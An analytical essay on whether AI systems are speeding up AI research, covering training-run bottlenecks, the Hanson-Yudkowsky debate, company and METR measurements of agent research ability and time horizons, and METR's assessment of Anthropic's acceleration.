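Suppose a company needs three months of research and then a three-month training run to produce each new generation of AI. If AI makes the research 100 times faster, the research takes about a day, but the training run still takes three months. The company can now produce four generations a year instead of two. Each could be a bigger step than before, because far more research would go into it, but even faster research would not allow a fifth, because four training runs fill the year.

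Chan and colleagues describe two ways around this. A company can keep improving a model after its main training run, or it can train more efficiently and reach a given level of capability sooner. If efficiency doubles, training a model as good as the last one takes six weeks instead of three months. A company in a race may prefer to spend the full three months and get a better model, so the wait is partly a choice. There is no direct evidence on how much either method can help.

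### Can one project get far ahead?

The limits described so far apply to a single laboratory. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson raised a different doubt in an exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected that one AI might improve itself from obscurity to world dominance. Hanson gave this a small chance, because he thought progress comes from many small advances spread across an economy.

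Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before almost anyone else. The team had the right ideas and a loop of self-improvement, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

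Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to count, because better tools left the minds of Engelbart's team as they were, whereas an AI could make its own mind larger, faster or better designed. He also thought most of the growth could happen inside the system, because each AI project wrote its own code and what one program had learned was of no use to another. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in incompatible forms and then settle on common standards, after which improvements spread. He also said that the leaders in past revolutions gained only a modest advantage. When farming spread, for example, many of the farmers' neighbours copied them and were not displaced.

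Later events fit neither man's view well. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right design, and today's models learned most of what they know in roughly that way. But he also said an AI would have to inherit much of what people already know, and these models did so by learning from human text. Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", but the leading systems have needed thousands of staff and enormous data centres.

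Ideas also leak, as Hanson expected. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by four months. That lead is small at today's pace, but if progress became ten times faster and rivals stayed four months behind, the leader would be ahead by an amount of progress that now takes 40 months. Rivals might catch up sooner by automating their own research, but a leader that kept its methods secret would be harder to copy.

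Hanson argues that there is a limit to how far one project can get ahead of the rest, but all of them could still move quickly. He guessed that an economy run by machine minds might double in size every week to month, so someone who accepts his argument about Engelbart still has reason to expect very rapid change.

### Slow progress and slow effects

A system can improve quickly in a laboratory while little changes outside it. STABL expects AI capabilities to keep improving fast, but thinks the pace of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. It gives the example of medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan don't regard this delay as fixed. They want to know whether computer simulations could replace some tests, and how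 regulators might change their procedures.

Clinical trials limit the effects of AI but do little to slow AI progress, because a company does not need a new drug to train its next model. A shortage of computers for experiments does slow progress. Slow adoption of AI in hospitals is therefore weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, and faster AI research is an equally weak reason to expect cures next year. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

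If businesses take decades to reorganise around AI, progress could still slow for lack of money. AI developers pay for their computers with revenue and investment, both of which depend on customers finding the systems useful. If that money falls short, developers may be unable to build the next round of data centres. A developer that used its existing computers for its own research would be less affected, for as long as it could pay to run them.

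## How much of their makers' work can AI systems do now?

In 2026, AI companies began to publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI systems. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves, and an AI model often did the scoring, so each figure is best read alongside its method. Broadly, AI systems are now good at carrying out a well-defined piece of research but much weaker at deciding what research to do.

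### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its coding agents were finishing a larger share of research tasks without human help. Between March and October, the share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The share depends heavily on the kind of work. The table adds figures from the same study, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

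| Work | Phase | Success without help |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | Run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | Several | 72% |
| Communication | Communicate | 69% |
| Analysis | Analyse | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | Build | 43% |
| Launching training runs | Run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | Build | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models for users | Build | 25% |

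An agent may need help far more often with one task than with another in the same phase. It can usually monitor a training run by itself, but it can launch one without help only about a third of the time.

OpenAI described its method in September and has since updated it. An AI agent sorts researchers' sessions by how long the task would have taken a person and by whether the session succeeded. The September figures left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which could make the published success rate quite inaccurate. If 30 of 100 sessions were uncertain and 32 of the other 70 succeeded, the published rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%.

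Success without any help is also a strict standard, because a colleague given a whole day's job would probably ask a question or two. In the September data, a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to give the agents. If researchers learn what agents are bad at and stop asking for it, the success rate can rise without any improvement in the agents. But researchers who come to trust the agents may also give them harder work, which would lower the success rate.

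OpenAI's staff clearly value its AI agents. When the company asked 101 of them what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). That comparison is close to a threshold in OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, which rated a model "High" for AI self-improvement if it helped about as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released at that level.

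### The share of work that Claude leads

Anthropic estimates how much of its AI research and development its own model, Claude, could lead. It rates the work on an automation scale from AL0 to AL5, and Claude does much of the rating. By this measure, Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Infobae explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran fully autonomously.

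Anthropic's 26% is a share of the company's research work, while OpenAI's 46% is a share of the tasks its researchers hand over to agents, so the lower figure does not mean that Anthropic is behind. If OpenAI's researchers handed over 30 of every 100 tasks and agents finished 46% of those, agents would complete about 14 of the 100 by themselves. Using Claude as a rater is a separate problem, because a model that misunderstands what a task requires may do it badly and also rate itself able to do it.

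Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. In the second quarter, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the number of lines, not their quality. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged these sessions, counting one as a success only if the agent clearly did the job without correction.

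In one such session, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag that caused the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates a person would have needed two to three days.

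Staff estimates of their own speed-up are less useful. In March 2026, the median answer among 130 research staff at Anthropic was that they produced about four times as much with Claude as without AI, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, informal votes on the company's Slack put the figure as high as 12 times. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data that autumn and called the votes very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People had answered with little thought, and a speed-up for one person does not mean an equal speed-up for the company. METR also heard that research at Anthropic advances mainly with AI assistance, and that fully autonomous contributions were still the exception but likely to matter more soon.

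### Tests with a fixed goal

AI systems do best when somebody else has set the goal and a computer can measure success. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Nobody has reported how far a person could get in a month, so the test shows only that Claude does far better than a person with one working day.

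A large speed-up also requires code with a lot of waste. METR ran a similar test on code with very little. Volunteers in a public contest had spent two years cutting the time it takes to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two. METR had six AI models start from a version that people had already improved many times, with a budget of up to $10,000 each, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. The apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise.

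METR estimated that the volunteers' work cost about $2,500 for each further 1% improvement, so people would have achieved roughly 4% for $10,000. The *expenditure horizon* is METR's term for the budget at which people and AI get equal results, and below which AI does better. Its estimates of this horizon ranged from zero to $3,300, so the agents were worth using only for small improvements. These models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and METR calls its figure for the cost of human work very uncertain. But people have probably spent years improving a frontier company's most important code too, so the contest may be a better guide than the 52-fold result to how much that code can still be improved.

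Anthropic has also tried a whole research project. In April 2026, it gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, as people may one day have to. The measure of success was a gap between two scores. The *floor* was how well the weak supervisor did alone, and the *ceiling* was how well the strong model did when it trained on correct answers. The share of the gap recovered is

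(result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).

For example, if the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, a result of 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week, which would be about 64.6 points on this scale. The agents recovered 97%, which would be 79.4 points.

The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared what they found. They had 800 hours in total, compared with 80 for two people working a 40-hour week. The computing cost roughly $18,000. Anthropic adds that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and that the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size it sells. The agents clearly did better research by the measure they had, but some of their findings may apply only to small models.

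### Time horizons

The best-known measure from outside the companies is METR's. A *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps:

1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, and their times determine each task's length.
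2. The AI attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. To find the 80% time horizon, set p to 0.8, which makes (t/h)^b equal to ¼. If b is 1, an AI with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two.

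In November 2026, METR published results on a new set of harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

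METR needed the new tasks because the old ones had become almost too easy for models. METR's January 2026 task suite had 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. When a model passes almost every task, the estimate of its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, depends on a few results on the longest tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of a model whose horizon METR could only place between 5 and 66 hours. In METR's March 2026 analysis, correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

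The trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. If those times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as testers typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number does not change their growth rate. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger testers, which could distort the trend, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

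### Hours on a benchmark, minutes at work

The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that horizons like these are badly misleading about AI research. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both published AI's success rates on their own staff's tasks. From these, Naam calculates that AI is 80% successful only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from benchmarks put the 80% horizon at about six and nine hours, which is 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

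Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for vague or impossible requests and for faults in the tools that agents use. He thinks the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change any of his conclusions much. But an 80% horizon is very sensitive to impossible tasks. If 15% of requests are impossible regardless of length, the agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On a curve with b equal to 1, that cuts its 80% horizon from a quarter of the 50% horizon to a sixteenth, so a small error in the estimated share of impossible tasks could change the estimated 80% horizon several-fold.

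The choice of 80% also affects the result more than one might expect. The table is based on a curve of the kind METR uses, fitted to OpenAI's published rates. For the fit, tasks of two to four hours are counted as 2.8 hours long, and tasks of four to eight hours as 5.7 hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
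| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These estimates are rough, because only two points determine each curve and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. (The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he adjusted his figure upwards.) Even so, they help explain his observation that OpenAI's horizon has grown much more slowly than forecasts predicted. At 80%, it grew by about a third in seven months. At 50%, it grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, but not nearly as slow as the 80% figures suggest.

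The higher standard is still reasonable for unsupervised work. An agent that succeeds at 80% of its tasks will finish about 11% of projects that require ten successful tasks in a row.

Part of the gap comes from the people who supplied the times. METR's testers are skilled programmers but new to each task, and a specialist who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. The same job might then count as ten hours on METR's scale and one hour at OpenAI. A full tenfold correction would shrink Naam's gaps to about threefold and fourfold. He mentions this point and replies that the gaps are much larger than tenfold. That is true, but he should still divide by ten, or whatever the right number is, before calling the rest a failure of the benchmarks. The benchmark side of his comparison is also a projection, based on the models' scores on a capability index, which combines many tests into one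 number, and a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points.

The rest of the gap probably comes from the work itself. Lee points out that benchmark tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check, which is often not true of tasks in a workplace. An OpenAI researcher's request may depend on a conversation from last week or on an undocumented quirk of the cluster. Benchmarks therefore measure what a model can do with a clearly specified task, rather than what it does with the requests that researchers actually make. Measures based on those requests are the better guide to how much of a laboratory's work AI will take over soon, and Naam is right that people have paid them too little attention.

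It is less clear whether the gap will last. Closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings. At METR's doubling rate, agents at OpenAI would reach today's projected benchmark horizon in about a year and a half, but at the rate the 80% figures imply for 2026, they would take many years.

### Choosing what to work on

OpenAI asked its researchers who had the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Infobae reports that those working on safety monitoring and on the later stages of training credited people with every idea they named for both models. Researchers in pre-training, the first and largest stage, did the same for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of them credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

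Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement directly. It picked 129 moments when a researcher using Claude on an open-ended problem had taken a detour. It then gave various Claude models the record of the session up to that point and asked each what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

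Anthropic chose these moments because the person was known to have chosen poorly, so it does not treat the study as a fair contest. The better model still failed to improve on the person's choice in 36% of cases. With only 129 cases, luck could move either figure by about eight percentage points. The improvement is encouraging evidence about small decisions within a project, such as which experiment to run next, but much weaker evidence about judging whether a project is worth starting.

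METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article suggests that this is because reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, works best with a quick and definite signal of success, and it may take a year to find out whether a new research direction has worked.

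A *shadow evaluation* tests whether agents can do a larger piece of research. They get the question of a paper that is not yet public, so they cannot look up the answer, and the paper's authors judge their work. In two such trials, the authors rejected the agents' work both times. Two projects are far too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may favour an approach like their own. However, the task was easier than a full research project because the agents were given the question.

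Anthropic thinks judgement may matter less than it seems. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. If choosing directions is only a few per cent of the work, people could do that part and leave the rest to AI. But the choice of direction determines what all the other work is worth. A company that could run ten times as many experiments but doesn't have ten times the computers has to choose among them much more carefully.

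Research taste could also be one more skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. One pre-training researcher at OpenAI told the company that they were still better than the agents at picking out ideas that deserved attention, but were not at all confident that this would last.

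## Has AI already sped up AI progress?

Agents can do much of a lab's work without making its models improve any sooner. At Anthropic, the amount of code per engineer began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026. But some of that code may have been for failed experiments, or for tools nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

More experiments don't prove faster progress either. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher said some experiments never used to happen because the coding alone could take two days, and that staff now try many more with AI's help. But if the researchers had been choosing well, the ideas they skipped were the less promising ones, so ten times as many experiments should produce fewer than ten times as many discoveries. The extra experiments also have to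 share the same computers. The rate at which finished models improve is a better measure of progress.

### Reading speed from an index

A single benchmark can't show this for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. Researchers therefore use a capability index. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chooses the values that best fit the models' actual results. The formula is roughly

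expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a is 0.1, the same model scores 27% on a benchmark ten points harder and 73% on one ten points easier. The index can therefore compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the two sets of tests.

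Researchers then plot capability against time and compare slopes. If an index rose by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, progress on it is 1.9 times as fast. As a rule of thumb, a five-point gain doubles a model's time horizon, so the horizon would now double nearly four times a year instead of twice.

The result depends on which benchmarks go into the index. Anthropic has its own version, called AECI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that AECI contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on the top of Epoch AI's index. He would watch Anthropic's version more closely, because coding and agent tasks matter more for AI research.

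Epoch AI has also found that whether progress appears to have sped up can depend on the measure. Its measures generally showed faster progress when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. One index, based on a coding test called WeirdML V2, did not. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions.

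### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed study of the question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29. Their combined time equaled that of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens.

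In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of what it saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, headcount, past efficiency gains, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

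METR's main finding is that Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Anthropic had earlier reported a figure of 1.7 in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. The estimate rose when METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October 2026.

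| What METR estimated | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement about well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. The evidence for some acceleration is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the specific figure of 1.9.

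The overall judgement in the last row compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It also draws on evidence that METR could not publish. Most but not all of the team agreed with the judgement.

### More computers, or more help from AI?

Anthropic has used more and more computing power for training, but this would explain a steeper line only if the growth itself had sped up. Training compute that grows at the same rate every year should keep adding to the index at about the same rate. METR compared Anthropic's training compute over time with its models' progress and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison without Anthropic's internal figures.

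METR was much less sure what caused the current acceleration. It roughly estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of it. On the simplest reading, if the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8, and without AI the rate would now be about 1.2.

Some of the reasons are public. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, and Anthropic's researchers said AI had greatly sped up work in their own areas. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR also thought a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted.

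This evidence is suggestive, but other things also changed in late 2025, and METR thinks they probably played a large part at first. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

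METR also looked for anything likely to stop progress in the next 12 months and found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, or data. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. But if no bottleneck appears, METR sees a significant risk that further gains in capability will speed up progress again.

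### Twelvefold staff, twofold progress

METR gave little weight to the Slack polls on productivity that Anthropic's staff answered with emoji reactions. The average answer, about 12 times, was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR had already found problems with this kind of evidence. When METR (2026) ran its own survey on AI use, it warned that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities accurately. In May, METR (2026) also criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report.

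Even a true 12-fold gain would not make AI progress 12 times as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She assumes that AI alone has doubled the overall rate of progress, then works backwards to how much faster the researchers must have become.

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. Let s be the share that used to come from algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, progress in algorithms has to become (1 + s)/s times as fast to double the total. That is 3 times if s is a half and 2.5 times if s is two-thirds.
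2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments does not change, making algorithms improve 3 times as fast takes 3², or 9, times as much research labour. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times, which gives 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher rate, the speed-up in labour has to be larger still, perhaps 10-fold.

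The result is close to the 12-fold figure from the polls, but the match is weak support for either number. Cotra's calculation shows how much help AI would have to give to double progress, not whether it gave that much.

The labour estimate depends a good deal on the share s. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. If s were 0.8, algorithms would have to improve only 2.25 times as fast, which by Cotra's second step would take about 5 times the labour instead of 9 times.

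Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This fits with his remark about algorithms, because researchers need computers to test which algorithms work. A company could therefore improve its algorithms faster by buying more computers for experiments, even if AI gave its researchers no extra help.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether a conclusion depended on what was removed. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

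Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable concern about a specific training method, but a weaker reason for withholding a simple ratio, such as how much faster training efficiency now improves than it did in 2024. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that says AI may soon double its pace of progress.

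The redactions make one of the two main conclusions harder to check than the other. Anyone can plot the scores of Anthropic's released models and see roughly whether the line gets steeper. Rodriguez reports that Karthik Tadepalli, who built a model of automated research, tried this on public data hoping to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced of it. But readers have to take the 80% figure almost entirely on trust.

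Bot Mutiny records other limits on METR's independence. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

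The study also shows how much outside access can add to a company's public reporting. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was literally true, but "about 2" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

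The difference mattered because a doubling of progress due to AI is an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold in July. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold.

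### One large training run

Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier Claude models, and a bigger run usually brings a one-time jump in ability. Suppose an ability index normally rises 10 points a year and one large run adds an extra 5. The index rises 15 points that year and 10 the next, so anyone who looked only at the first year would see a 1.5-times speed-up that wouldn't last. Toby Ord, who wrote about the mathematics of intelligence explosions, allowed for such a jump and got a speed-up of about 1.4 times, according to Rodriguez.

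Later models are the best test of this, because the line should not stay steep after a single jump. METR found that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely. Kaplan adds that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that public estimates have usually been too high. This suggests that large training runs explain less than outsiders thought, though it doesn't rule out a jump at Mythos.

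The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. He describes METR's reasoning fairly, but his reply won't persuade anyone who wants to judge the other reasons for themselves.

### Did Anthropic catch up?

A company that starts out slower than its rivals can double its pace just by catching up with them. If Anthropic's index used to rise 10 points a year while the industry norm was 13.5, a rise of 19 would be 1.9 times Anthropic's old rate but only 1.4 times the norm. METR got a ratio of 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Its two explanations are that Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

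The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic have each sped up once, at different times, and that the frontier as a whole has not sped up twice. On Epoch AI's index, the best models began to improve about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also about doubled.

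Nobody credited coding agents with the change at OpenAI, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough to have caused it. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic's acceleration is the same change a year later, caused by training models to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning.

This is the best of the alternative explanations, because it accounts for the size and shape of Anthropic's change. It also makes OpenAI a useful comparison. OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on agents too, so if agents had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, one might expect OpenAI's line to have bent a second time. On the public data, it has stayed roughly straight since 2024.

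But those data are sparse, and they leave out OpenAI's unreleased models, which are the most likely to show a recent change. METR also had internal data on reinforcement learning at Anthropic and still thought AI was the main cause by October 2026. METR could agree with much of nostalgebraist's account of 2025, since it attributes a large part of that year's acceleration to other causes. They differ mostly over what has kept the line steep since then.

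### Spending, and the view from Google

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not show how much came from AI. It is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because AI companies also spend money on staff, data and computers for experiments. If all of these grew faster in 2025 and 2026, progress could have sped up without AI doing any of the research.

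Google DeepMind studied its own progress and found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and investment in its organisation.

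A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International (November 2026). The two statements are compatible. As ideas get harder to find, progress slows unless something makes up for it, and help from AI could keep the line from flattening. But a straight line could equally mean that AI's help has made little difference so far, and Kavukcuoglu's remark includes no measurement that would show which explanation is right.

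### Progress on what a computer can mark

Anthropic's index mostly covers tasks whose results a computer can check. These are also the easiest tasks to train a model on, so scores could rise quickly without progress on open-ended work speeding up. OpenAI's agents have improved more slowly on researchers' real requests than benchmark forecasts predicted, which somewhat supports this worry.

The index can also make progress look too slow, because its benchmarks are increasingly saturated. In the formula above, with a at 0.1, a model 30 points above a benchmark's difficulty scores 95% and one 40 points above scores 98%, so a few faulty questions could hide a large improvement. Rodriguez notes that AI's mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even as AI solves problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. METR lists both possibilities among the ways its estimate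 could be wrong, along with signs that some growth rates have recently risen further.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Several of these explanations could be partly true at once, but they lead to different predictions. The most useful data are largely figures that companies already have.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is doing more of the research | The teams that gain most from AI speed up most, and progress speeds up again when better agents arrive | Gains in training efficiency and use of AI, by team and month |
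| Anthropic caught up, or adopted reasoning training late | One bend, then a steady line; most of the gain comes from reinforcement learning | Gains from each stage of training |
| The baseline was unusually slow | Little acceleration at companies that were already ahead | Scores for every company's unreleased models, dated by first internal use |
| Spending grew faster | Progress keeps pace with staff, data and experiments | Quarterly figures for each input |
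| Only easy-to-score tasks sped up | Open-ended work improves at its old rate | A fixed set of open-ended tasks, which experts grade without knowing the model |

Records alone may not show whether AI has sped up progress, because spending, hiring and the use of AI have all grown together. A trial could separate their effects. A company could randomly assign some teams to use year-old models for two months, while giving every team the same staff and computers. It would then measure how much each team reduced the computing needed to reach a fixed score, since counting lines of code would be misleading. If METR's estimates are right, work without AI would go about 40% more slowly, at a rate of 1.2 instead of 2. The slowdown with year-old models should be smaller, since those models already gave some help.

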